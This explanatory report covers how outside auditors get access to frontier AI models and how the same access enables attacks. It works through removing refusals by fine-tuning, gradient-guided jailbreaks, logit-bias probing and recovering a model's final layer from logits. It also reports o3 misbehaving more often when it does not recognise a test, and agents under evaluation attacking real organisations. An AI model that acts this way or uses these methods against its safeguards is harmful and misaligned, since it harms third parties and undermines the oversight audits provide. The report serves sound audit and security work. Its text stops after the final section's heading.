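# Giving outside auditors access to AI models, and how the same access can be used to attack them

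## What auditors ask for and how the access can be turned to harm

In an audit of an AI model, a person or organisation outside the developer tests the model or checks the developer's claims about it. The auditors of the most capable language models are a small group that includes the research organisations METR and Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

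Most auditors send a model text prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and read its replies. Deeper access exists, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists the further access auditors want: the model's unedited reasoning text, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with reduced safeguards, and the model's internal activations. Each of these would also help someone who wanted to steal the model, remove its safeguards or misuse it.

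### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, using the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The intermediate results are the activations, and they differ with every prompt. The last layer produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula with the name softmax turns logits into probabilities:

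p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Suppose a model has been safety-trained to refuse any request that hints at burglary, and a user asks it, "How do I pick a lock?" Real vocabularies are enormous, but in this example only three tokens can start the reply: "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), "Sure" and "First". If their logits are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

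Someone with a chat window sees mostly refusals, and a "Sure" about once in nine tries. Someone who can read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities (here −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17), learns how likely all three tokens are from a single query. This advantage is small with three fairly common tokens, but if "Sure" had a probability of one in ten thousand, an auditor who could only sample would need ten thousand tries on average to see it once. The refusal rate also depends on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model refuses 98 per cent of the time, so an auditor needs to know the temperature to interpret a refusal rate.

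Activations are the intermediate values a model computes between the prompt and the logits. A pattern in the middle layers may track whether the model should refuse a request. Reading that pattern gives an auditor some evidence of whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. But an attacker who can overwrite the pattern may get the answer without changing the prompt.

A gradient measures, for each number that represents the prompt, how fast a chosen score would change if that number moved slightly. The score could be the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "I", here 2 − 4 = −2. A prompt can only change by whole tokens, so nobody can adjust these numbers gradually, but the gradient shows which token swaps are worth trying. This helps auditors find the worst case before release, but also helps attackers write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety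 training should make it refuse.

Fine-tuning also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the weights instead of the prompt. The trainer pairs the prompt with a reply that begins "Sure" and computes a loss, −log p("Sure"), which is 2.17 here. The slope of that loss is +0.84 for the logit of "I", −0.89 for "Sure" and +0.04 for "First", so a small change to the weights that reduces the loss lowers the logit of "I" and raises that of "Sure". After enough examples, the refusal disappears from that copy of the model. Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this on their own hardware, where the developer can't see it.

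### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out terms that later work on audits has largely kept.

| Access | What the auditor gets | With the lock-picking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Read the reply, reword the question, try again |
| Grey-box | Also a partial view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations | Read off the −2.17 for "Sure" |
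| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Compute which wording raises "Sure", or train the refusal away |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Look up whether safety training covered burglary at all |

An intermediate option, "de facto" white-box access, lets the auditor run any white-box method through an interface but not copy the weights.

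Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which grades access from AL1 to AL3, classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. It classes access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse, as black-box. These labels are therefore a poor guide to the danger, because a developer can grant only black-box access to a model that will answer anything.

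### Where structured access came from

The idea of letting outsiders use a model without giving them a copy began as an answer to the question of whether researchers should publish their models. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model file is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the file gives away both. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the model without letting them copy it. OpenAI did this with its early language model GPT-3, which it made available to approved users through an API.

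Shevlane divided the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it. Without controls on modification, a user could retrain the model to remove the restrictions. He thought withholding a few pieces of information was no substitute for these controls. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the code that generates text. Users could run the full chatbot if they could find replacement code online, and otherwise could not use it at all.

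In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane raised a difficult question for audits, which is how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker can steal the model. Bucknall and Trager asked what access researchers need. They read 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted the uses of a model into sampling (sending prompts and reading replies), fine-tuning, inspecting the internals and modifying them, with background information about the model as a separate category. Sampling was mostly enough for evaluation work, but interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, needed nearly every kind of access. They gathered the papers in April 2023, when tests mostly involved watching behaviour, and their interviewees expected that to change. They recommended granting each project the least access it needs and keeping the sensitive kinds for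 trusted researchers.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, added the question of who gets access. They describe an access decision as a combination of an aspect of the model, a style of use and a group of people. They also warned that limits on the style of use can fail, since a user may extract information about one component through permitted access to another. Too little access also causes problems, such as delaying safety research and giving the companies more power. They acknowledged that most of the argument on either side rested on theory rather than data.

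### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued that tests from the outside can show that a failure exists but provide little evidence about whether others remain. Auditors cannot search the whole space of inputs, so they test the ones they think of and tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that someone planted in training). A refusal of the lock-picking prompt may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a black-box auditor cannot study the two separately. A developer who knows the test questions can patch the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve these problems, because language models' explanations often do not match what produced the answer.

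Sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's opinions, is one example of where white-box access helps. A black-box auditor can look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box auditor can also try to train a classifier to tell, from the model's activations alone, whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the auditor has better evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics than any number of transcripts could provide.

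Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards to go with deeper access. The technical safeguards keep the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors either work through a research API or write their tests against a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. Later proposals add secure enclaves, which are protected hardware whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The physical safeguard is a secure room at the developer's site, modeled on nuclear inspections. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing and include confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement, and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues thought these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that a developer's own employees pose, but they were arguing from other industries, and nobody had measured this for AI.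 They also conceded that withholding the weights is not enough, since an interface that returned the products of weights and activations might let a user reconstruct the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need and counts its lower risk as an advantage. It argues that outputs are at least guaranteed to show how the system behaves in practice.

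That guarantee looks weaker now that models can often detect when they are being tested. In an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the experimenters removed the passages of reasoning in which o3 recognised a test. Removing them requires editing the model's reasoning as it works, which a standard API does not allow. Apollo's business is running such evaluations, so it has a stake in the answer, but a near doubling is hard to dismiss.

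Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the question directly by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying each one's depth of access to the model, number of queries and size. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the inner layers was decisive in catching a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the training examples. The first two tasks used small, purpose-built classifiers, which limits how far those results apply to frontier models, and a better-designed auditor might do better with the same resources. Still, the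 word "insufficient" in the title of the 2024 paper seems right for detecting deception but too strong for a simple statistical check.

### Knowing how a model is built and being able to run it

Charnock and colleagues, in their January paper, treat "model access" and "model information" as separate permissions, because a person can have one without the other. Anyone with an API login can use a model while knowing almost nothing about how it was built. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, were in the opposite position when they worked inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 as embedded evaluators to investigate an incident. They read transcripts of what the model had done but could not query it.

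A researcher can modify a model's internals without being able to view them. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can set some activations to zero and watch what changes in the output without seeing the activations' original values.

The distinction matters because a developer can cancel a login but not what someone has learned. Weights are the worst case because anyone with a copy can run the model, and leaked copies can't be recalled. In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

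### Five routes from an audit to harm

Harm can occur if the auditor misuses the access, someone steals it from the auditor, the public has the same interface, the findings leak, or the model acts outside the test.

Misuse by the auditor is the obvious worry, but it has the least evidence behind it. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. A more mundane risk is that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another. Such misuse could compromise the safeguards and the developer's trade secrets, and a cyberattack would also harm its victims. Both scenarios are arguments about what could happen rather than reports of actual incidents. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, acknowledge that some of the threats in their catalogue are hypothetical.

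Stealing access is an ordinary computer crime. In August 2025, intruders reportedly stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take data from its customers' accounts. A thief could use an auditor's credentials in the same way, and the harm would depend on the access they gave. A chat login would let the thief use the model's abilities, while white-box credentials could let the thief copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor.

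In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small online group had accessed Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) added that the group got in on the day the model was announced. Because the credentials belonged to a member of the group, the case looks as much like misuse as theft. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment.

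Developers sell the same functions to customers, so attackers can often misuse them without an auditor's access, and stricter rules for auditors would not prevent this. OpenAI, for instance, offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through its public API. Goyal and colleagues cite published work in which ordinary API access was enough to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, jailbreak it, or distil it, which means training a cheaper imitation on its outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models on a large scale. These attacks threaten trade secrets and safeguards, and a good enough imitation gives the attacker much of the value of the weights without access to them.

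The better an audit is, the more dangerous its findings are, because a report showing which attacks work on which systems is useful to attackers. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, which no developer can patch centrally. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes asking whether a publication merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort of exploiting it, and suggests releasing aggregate results and sanitised examples. Secrecy agreements offer limited protection. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues cite the precedent of a US federal court ordering the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's forensic report on a breach. Disclosing an audit report would mainly threaten the model's safeguards, but also any trade secrets in the report.

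The last route to harm doesn't require anyone to intend it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from within a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the same month, agents under test at AISI targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, the sort of conditions auditors request to see what a model can do. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agents took unsanctioned action in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two tests, but none of these actions succeeded or caused known harm. This route puts third parties at risk who never agreed to take part. In May 2026, Hurel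 and colleagues had listed model misbehaviour as a category of risk but set it aside to focus on human actors.

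## Proposed access levels and risk ratings

Developers still decide most access questions case by case. The European Union has tried to set a common expectation in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel et al.).

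Charnock and colleagues used the Code's measures and appendices to work out what that commitment covers. Evaluators who monitor a model after its release must get access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations and to its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Evaluation teams must also receive the model's specification, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training data, test sets and earlier results, but only as appropriate to the risk and the method of testing. Under the Code, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

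The Code doesn't make clear what "appropriate" means. It lists three standards a developer might meet ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes") but doesn't tie any of them to a particular kind of access, so a developer could offer or withhold log-probabilities and defend either choice. Charnock and colleagues add that following best practice, or even the state of the art, is not necessarily enough to comply.

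Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its original timetable the Commission could fine developers for breaches from August 2026. Signatories can point to the Code as evidence that they comply, while other developers have to show compliance some other way.

### Audit requirements in the United States

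Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes the audits it requires as annual, independent reviews of developers' safety practices. Such audits are a weaker check than the one described in PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), which says the law forces the largest companies to prove their systems safe before the public can use them. A developer may release several models between audits, and an auditor can review many practices from documents and interviews without access to a model.

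A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, and would vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors took the bill from a broader package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). They want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so the bill could displace the Illinois law.

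OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the bill and wanted to add language on containing models. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

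### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to make the Code's wording more concrete. The levels cover model access and model information, and add a third factor, the time an evaluator has. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the safety classifiers' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; direct access to the safety classifiers |
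| Training data | Excluded sources; included topics with both peaceful and harmful uses; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training; model specification | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected and protected them |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data access; sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding, the software that lets a model act over many steps |
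| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; results on how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of the filters; refusal logic | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data, including adversarial prompts; rules on employees' access |
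| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; release decisions that depend on the result |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The match with the Code is based on the Code's text and on what developers had already done. Developers had set precedents for AL2. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safeguards with details of the design and known weaknesses. There was no known precedent for AL3. Researchers had used white-box methods to uncover harmful behaviour in open-weight models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had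 tried them on a closed model.

AL1 is labeled "best practice", but few evaluators had received all the access it includes. It combines the best of what different developers had done with what the Code seems to require. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in AL1. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month as the AL1 proposal, reported that evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's chain of thought or even basic documentation of its training. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information about current access, and that others may interpret the Code differently.

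AL1 also gives evaluators more information than its description, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests. It includes the design of the filters and the refusal logic, which Charnock and colleagues class as "substantial" information elsewhere in the same paper. They include it because evaluators are expected under the Code to test whether the safeguards work. Anyone who stole an AL1 evaluator's documents would therefore learn how the public version's defences work.

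Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks, because developers can keep the model behind an API and bind evaluators with confidentiality agreements. They also warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that a leaked fine-tuning dataset could help people misuse the model. Their confidence therefore depends on the safeguards. Like Casper and colleagues, they defend these mostly with examples from other industries.

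Developers can choose different levels in different rows. Log-probabilities give more precise estimates from fewer samples, so they can partly make up for a short evaluation. Other limits are harder to make up for. An evaluator with black-box access will struggle to find a backdoor even if they can read the whole training dataset, and full internal reports are of little use to someone who has only a week to study them.

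### Three places for fine-tuning

Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box only when evaluators use their own loss function (the score that training tries to reduce), and otherwise as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists custom fine-tuning in one table as outside-the-box access, along with source code and training data, but another table lists fine-tuning as access to the system, along with sampling and the weights.

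Casper co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement is probably about labels and not about what fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning could be classed as white-box access because it changes the weights, or as grey-box access because an evaluator who uploads examples to a developer's service never sees those weights. The case for calling it outside-the-box access is weaker, although fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the developer deploys.

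Papers also classify other kinds of access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats access to a helpful-only model, which other work treats as black-box, as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who say they use the same three levels, put it in AL2.

If a developer's contract promises an evaluator "grey-box access", the evaluator can train the refusals out of the model under Charnock and colleagues' definition, but not under Casper and colleagues'. A contract or regulation would be safer if it listed the permitted operations.

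### Access and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also has a numbered scale, but its levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through an API, and largely takes the company's word for the rest. The paper roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff. It can expose negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but probably not sophisticated fraud.

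At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to all the company's models for several years. AAL-4 is for a company that might be actively cheating, and includes hardware inspections and unannounced visits. In January 2026 the paper treated AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and the top two levels as not yet feasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

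Deeper access to a model would not be enough to move an audit up this scale. Developers run many models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could examine the flagship model thoroughly, correctly report that it was well controlled, and miss a riskier one that only employees use. A company with a well-defended public API could also have poorly defended storage for its weights, which an auditor could not discover through white-box access to the model.

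### The RUSI risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate the danger of each kind of access. Their Access–Risk Matrix, developed with a RUSI taskforce and published in May 2026, sets types of access against types of harm. It has seven categories of risk, plus "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real-world harm, which they treat as a possible result of the others.

A HIGH rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access meaningfully helps but is not the main mechanism. LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives the paper's ratings for four types of access, with a dash for combinations considered not applicable.

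| Risk | What it covers | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the weights, or imitating the model from its outputs | MED | HIGH | MED | MED |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | LOW | MED | – | LOW |
| Model manipulation | Lasting changes, such as backdoors or the removal of safety controls | – | – | HIGH | MED |
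| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Getting past the safeguards without changing the model | HIGH | MED | HIGH | LOW |
| Weaponisation | Using the model to do real-world harm | MED | MED | HIGH | MED |
| Accidental exposure | Leaks through error or poor protection | LOW | HIGH | MED | MED |
| Credential compromise | Use of stolen logins | MED | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Access persistence | Access that stays open after the audit ends | MED | – | HIGH | HIGH |

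Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the most dangerous type of access, with four HIGH ratings. They rank querying among the least dangerous overall, along with access to evaluation data and results. But they stress that no type of access is free of risk, since even a chat interface may be enough to distil a model. Access to training data gets a HIGH rating for capability reconstruction because the datasets and training methods amount to a blueprint. Access to evaluation results gets only a MED rating for jailbreaks, though an attacker can learn from them which defences are known to fail.

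As defined, the ratings describe how much an attack depends on a type of access. Querying is rated HIGH for jailbreaks because jailbreaks are done by querying. Someone who can see inside a model should find better attacks, but reading internals is rated only MED because it makes jailbreaks easier and isn't how they are carried out. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings "severity levels", but the ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so a developer couldn't add up the HIGHs to measure expected harm.

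This also explains part of an apparent conflict over AL2. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks, but it includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues count as changing a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues are describing the risk they expect with safeguards in place, while the matrix rates what the access makes possible before anyone adds controls.

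### Controls and who is responsible

For most of the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. They assign responsibility for each group of controls either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly.

| Risk | Developer's responsibility | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, environments that block export, watermarked outputs | Session logs, staff screening, secure storage and later destruction of data |
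| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the task, need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs in order to train an imitation |
| Jailbreak | Isolated environments for fine-tuning | Time limits on adversarial testing, agreements on disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access according to clearance or the scope of the audit | Vetting, prompt reports of dangerous capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
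| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves and tools that prevent data loss | Security training, duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication, hardware keys, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity, a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of logins | Checks when the audit ends, searches for dormant accounts |

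The table has no separate row for model manipulation, although this is the risk where changing a model's internals does the most lasting damage. The nearest control is the isolated fine-tuning environment in the row for jailbreaks. It would help if evaluators worked on a separate copy that the developer later deleted, but Hurel and colleagues don't specify this. They also write that some controls are for evaluators alone, but they don't assign any to them.

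Most of the list is ordinary computer security, and much of it would hardly hinder an audit. Expiring logins, for example, don't make a test less rigorous. Other controls would interfere with the audit. A developer who reviews session logs and query patterns to catch an evaluator copying the model will also see the evaluator's test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for test environments that prevent this, so that developers can't prepare their models for the test, and it reports that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. Limits on API use, which Hurel and colleagues suggest against theft, would also interfere, because evaluators need large numbers of queries to get reliable statistics. *Frontier AI Auditing* already describes the limits they work under as "crushingly low".

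A developer that fully monitors an evaluator will also learn what is on the test, unless some safeguard prevents it. For example, a neutral third party could hold the logs and open them only if it suspected theft, or an enclave could hide the questions from the developer.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The matrix records expert judgement. Hurel and colleagues developed it through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations, drawing on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier AI companies. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Hurel and colleagues cite research and public incidents for many of the entries, but they don't publish vote counts or any measure of how far the experts agreed, so a reader can't tell whether a MED rating was a consensus or a compromise between people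 who wanted HIGH and LOW.

The real incidents offer little help because, as Hurel and colleagues say themselves, most have nothing to do with audits. They illustrate credential theft with the chatbot supplier's stolen login tokens, capability reconstruction with a Google employee whom prosecutors accused of taking trade secrets, and weaponisation with a criminal who used Claude for extortion. Their example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on an open-source model, although the paper is supposed to cover only closed models. For access persistence, they cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. They concede that this was a configuration mistake, and no login had outlived its purpose. Of their main examples, only the LLaMA leak began with outside researchers who had a developer's permission to use a model.

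Google, which supported the project, is a developer that can grant or refuse access, and high risk ratings would give it reasons to refuse. It is hard to see where that interest might have influenced the result, since Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want secure access to become routine. The more serious difficulty is that developers hold much of the evidence. Disclosure of incidents is limited, and Hurel and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to separate risks that have materialised from theoretical ones.

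The paper calls its ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive". It says that its lists of risks and controls are incomplete, that developers should adjust the ratings to the circumstances, and that the matrix should be revised as data from real audits comes in. The paper also shows signs of being a draft, since its summary mentions six types of access, its methods chapter seven, and its matrix eight.

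Each row also combines kinds of access that an auditor would request separately, a problem that is harder to fix with more data. "Reading internals" includes both activations and weights. Its HIGH rating for theft makes sense for the weights, but activations alone don't provide a copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues include the weights in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and logits for AL3 and don't mention a copy of the weights. A developer who applied the HIGH rating to all AL3 access might refuse an auditor who only wanted to study activations through an API.

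"Changing internals" also combines direct editing of the weights with a fine-tuning service, where the developer can inspect the data and keep the resulting model. "Querying" covers everything from the final text of a reply to the logits behind it, with a single MED rating for theft. A developer deciding whether to give an auditor log-probabilities as well as text would find the same rating for both, although log-probabilities reveal far more about the model.

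## Token probabilities: recovering part of a commercial model

Log-probabilities let an auditor measure behaviour that is too rare to find by sampling, but an attacker can also use them to work out some of the model's weights.

### Measuring a one-in-ten-thousand answer

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. If users send that prompt a million times a day, they will get the harmful answer about 100 times a day. An auditor who can only sample, and who sends the prompt 10,000 times, has a 37 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000) of never seeing it. Getting that chance down to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 samples. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 10 per cent takes a million, because the typical error, as a fraction of the true rate, is about 1/√(np) for n samples and a probability p. That many samples are hard to collect under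 the low query limits auditors have.

An auditor with access to log-probabilities can supply a harmful answer and read how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the answer is three tokens long, and their probabilities, each given the tokens before it, are 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001, or in logarithms −6.91 − 1.61 − 0.69 = −9.21. Getting this figure takes at most three queries and involves no sampling error. If an update to the model doubles the answer's probability, the sum rises to −8.52 and the auditor sees the change immediately. An auditor relying on sampling would need over 100,000 samples from each version to be reasonably sure of the change.

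The 0.0001 covers only one wording of the answer, though, and a model could phrase the same advice in thousands of ways, so the figure is a minimum for the rate of harm. If the model reasons before it answers, the answer's probability also depends on that reasoning, so the auditor has to sample many passages of reasoning and average the probability over them. This is less noisy than counting answers, but it helps little if only one passage in 10,000 leads to harm.

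Most interfaces also return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. This hardly matters for a yes-or-no question. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), language models gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths problems. Limiting the log-probabilities to the top 20 tokens changed AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate right from wrong, by less than 0.0001. But the first token of the harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, so it may well fall outside the top 20.

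The auditor can make a hidden token appear in the results if the interface offers a logit bias, a number that the user adds to a token's logit before softmax. Suppose the most likely token has a log-probability of −0.17. When the auditor adds 20 to the hidden token's logit, that token becomes the most likely, with a log-probability of about 0, and the previous top token drops to −13.26. The hidden token is now 13.26 ahead, so without the extra 20 it was 6.74 behind, and its true log-probability is −0.17 − 6.74 = −6.91. A user who repeats this for every token can recover the log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

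### How the scores give away the last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker could use those scores to recover part of a model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, the hidden vector, by a large matrix of weights to get the logits. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In the smallest version of LLaMA, for instance, 4,096 numbers produce 32,000 logits. The logits therefore can't vary independently, and an attacker can work out the matrix from how they vary together.

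In a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, each token has two weights. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the first weight by the first hidden number and the second weight by the second, then adding the two products.

| Token | Weights | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (2, −1) |
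|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

An attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 equals the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1, which would be very unlikely if the model could set all five logits freely. The logits for any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because that prompt's hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Since two columns are enough to build all the others, the attacker concludes that the hidden vector has two numbers.

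The logits from n prompts form a matrix Q = WH, where W holds the weights of the last layer and H holds the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning its largest number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed h, the length of a hidden vector. With more than h varied prompts, the rank almost always equals h. To find h, the attacker sends prompts until new ones stop increasing the rank.

On a real model, rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the official 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

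The attacker can also use these logits to recover the layer itself, with one ambiguity. In the toy model, the logits for prompts 1 and 2 can serve as substitute weights: (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C, (0, 5) for D and (5, 0) for E. These differ from the true weights but keep the same relations between tokens. In both sets, C is the sum of A and B, and D is twice A minus B. The attacker can't get any closer from the logits alone, because a linear change like this to the weights can be cancelled by the opposite change to the hidden vectors, which leaves the output the same. This is called recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation".

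### What the attack recovered

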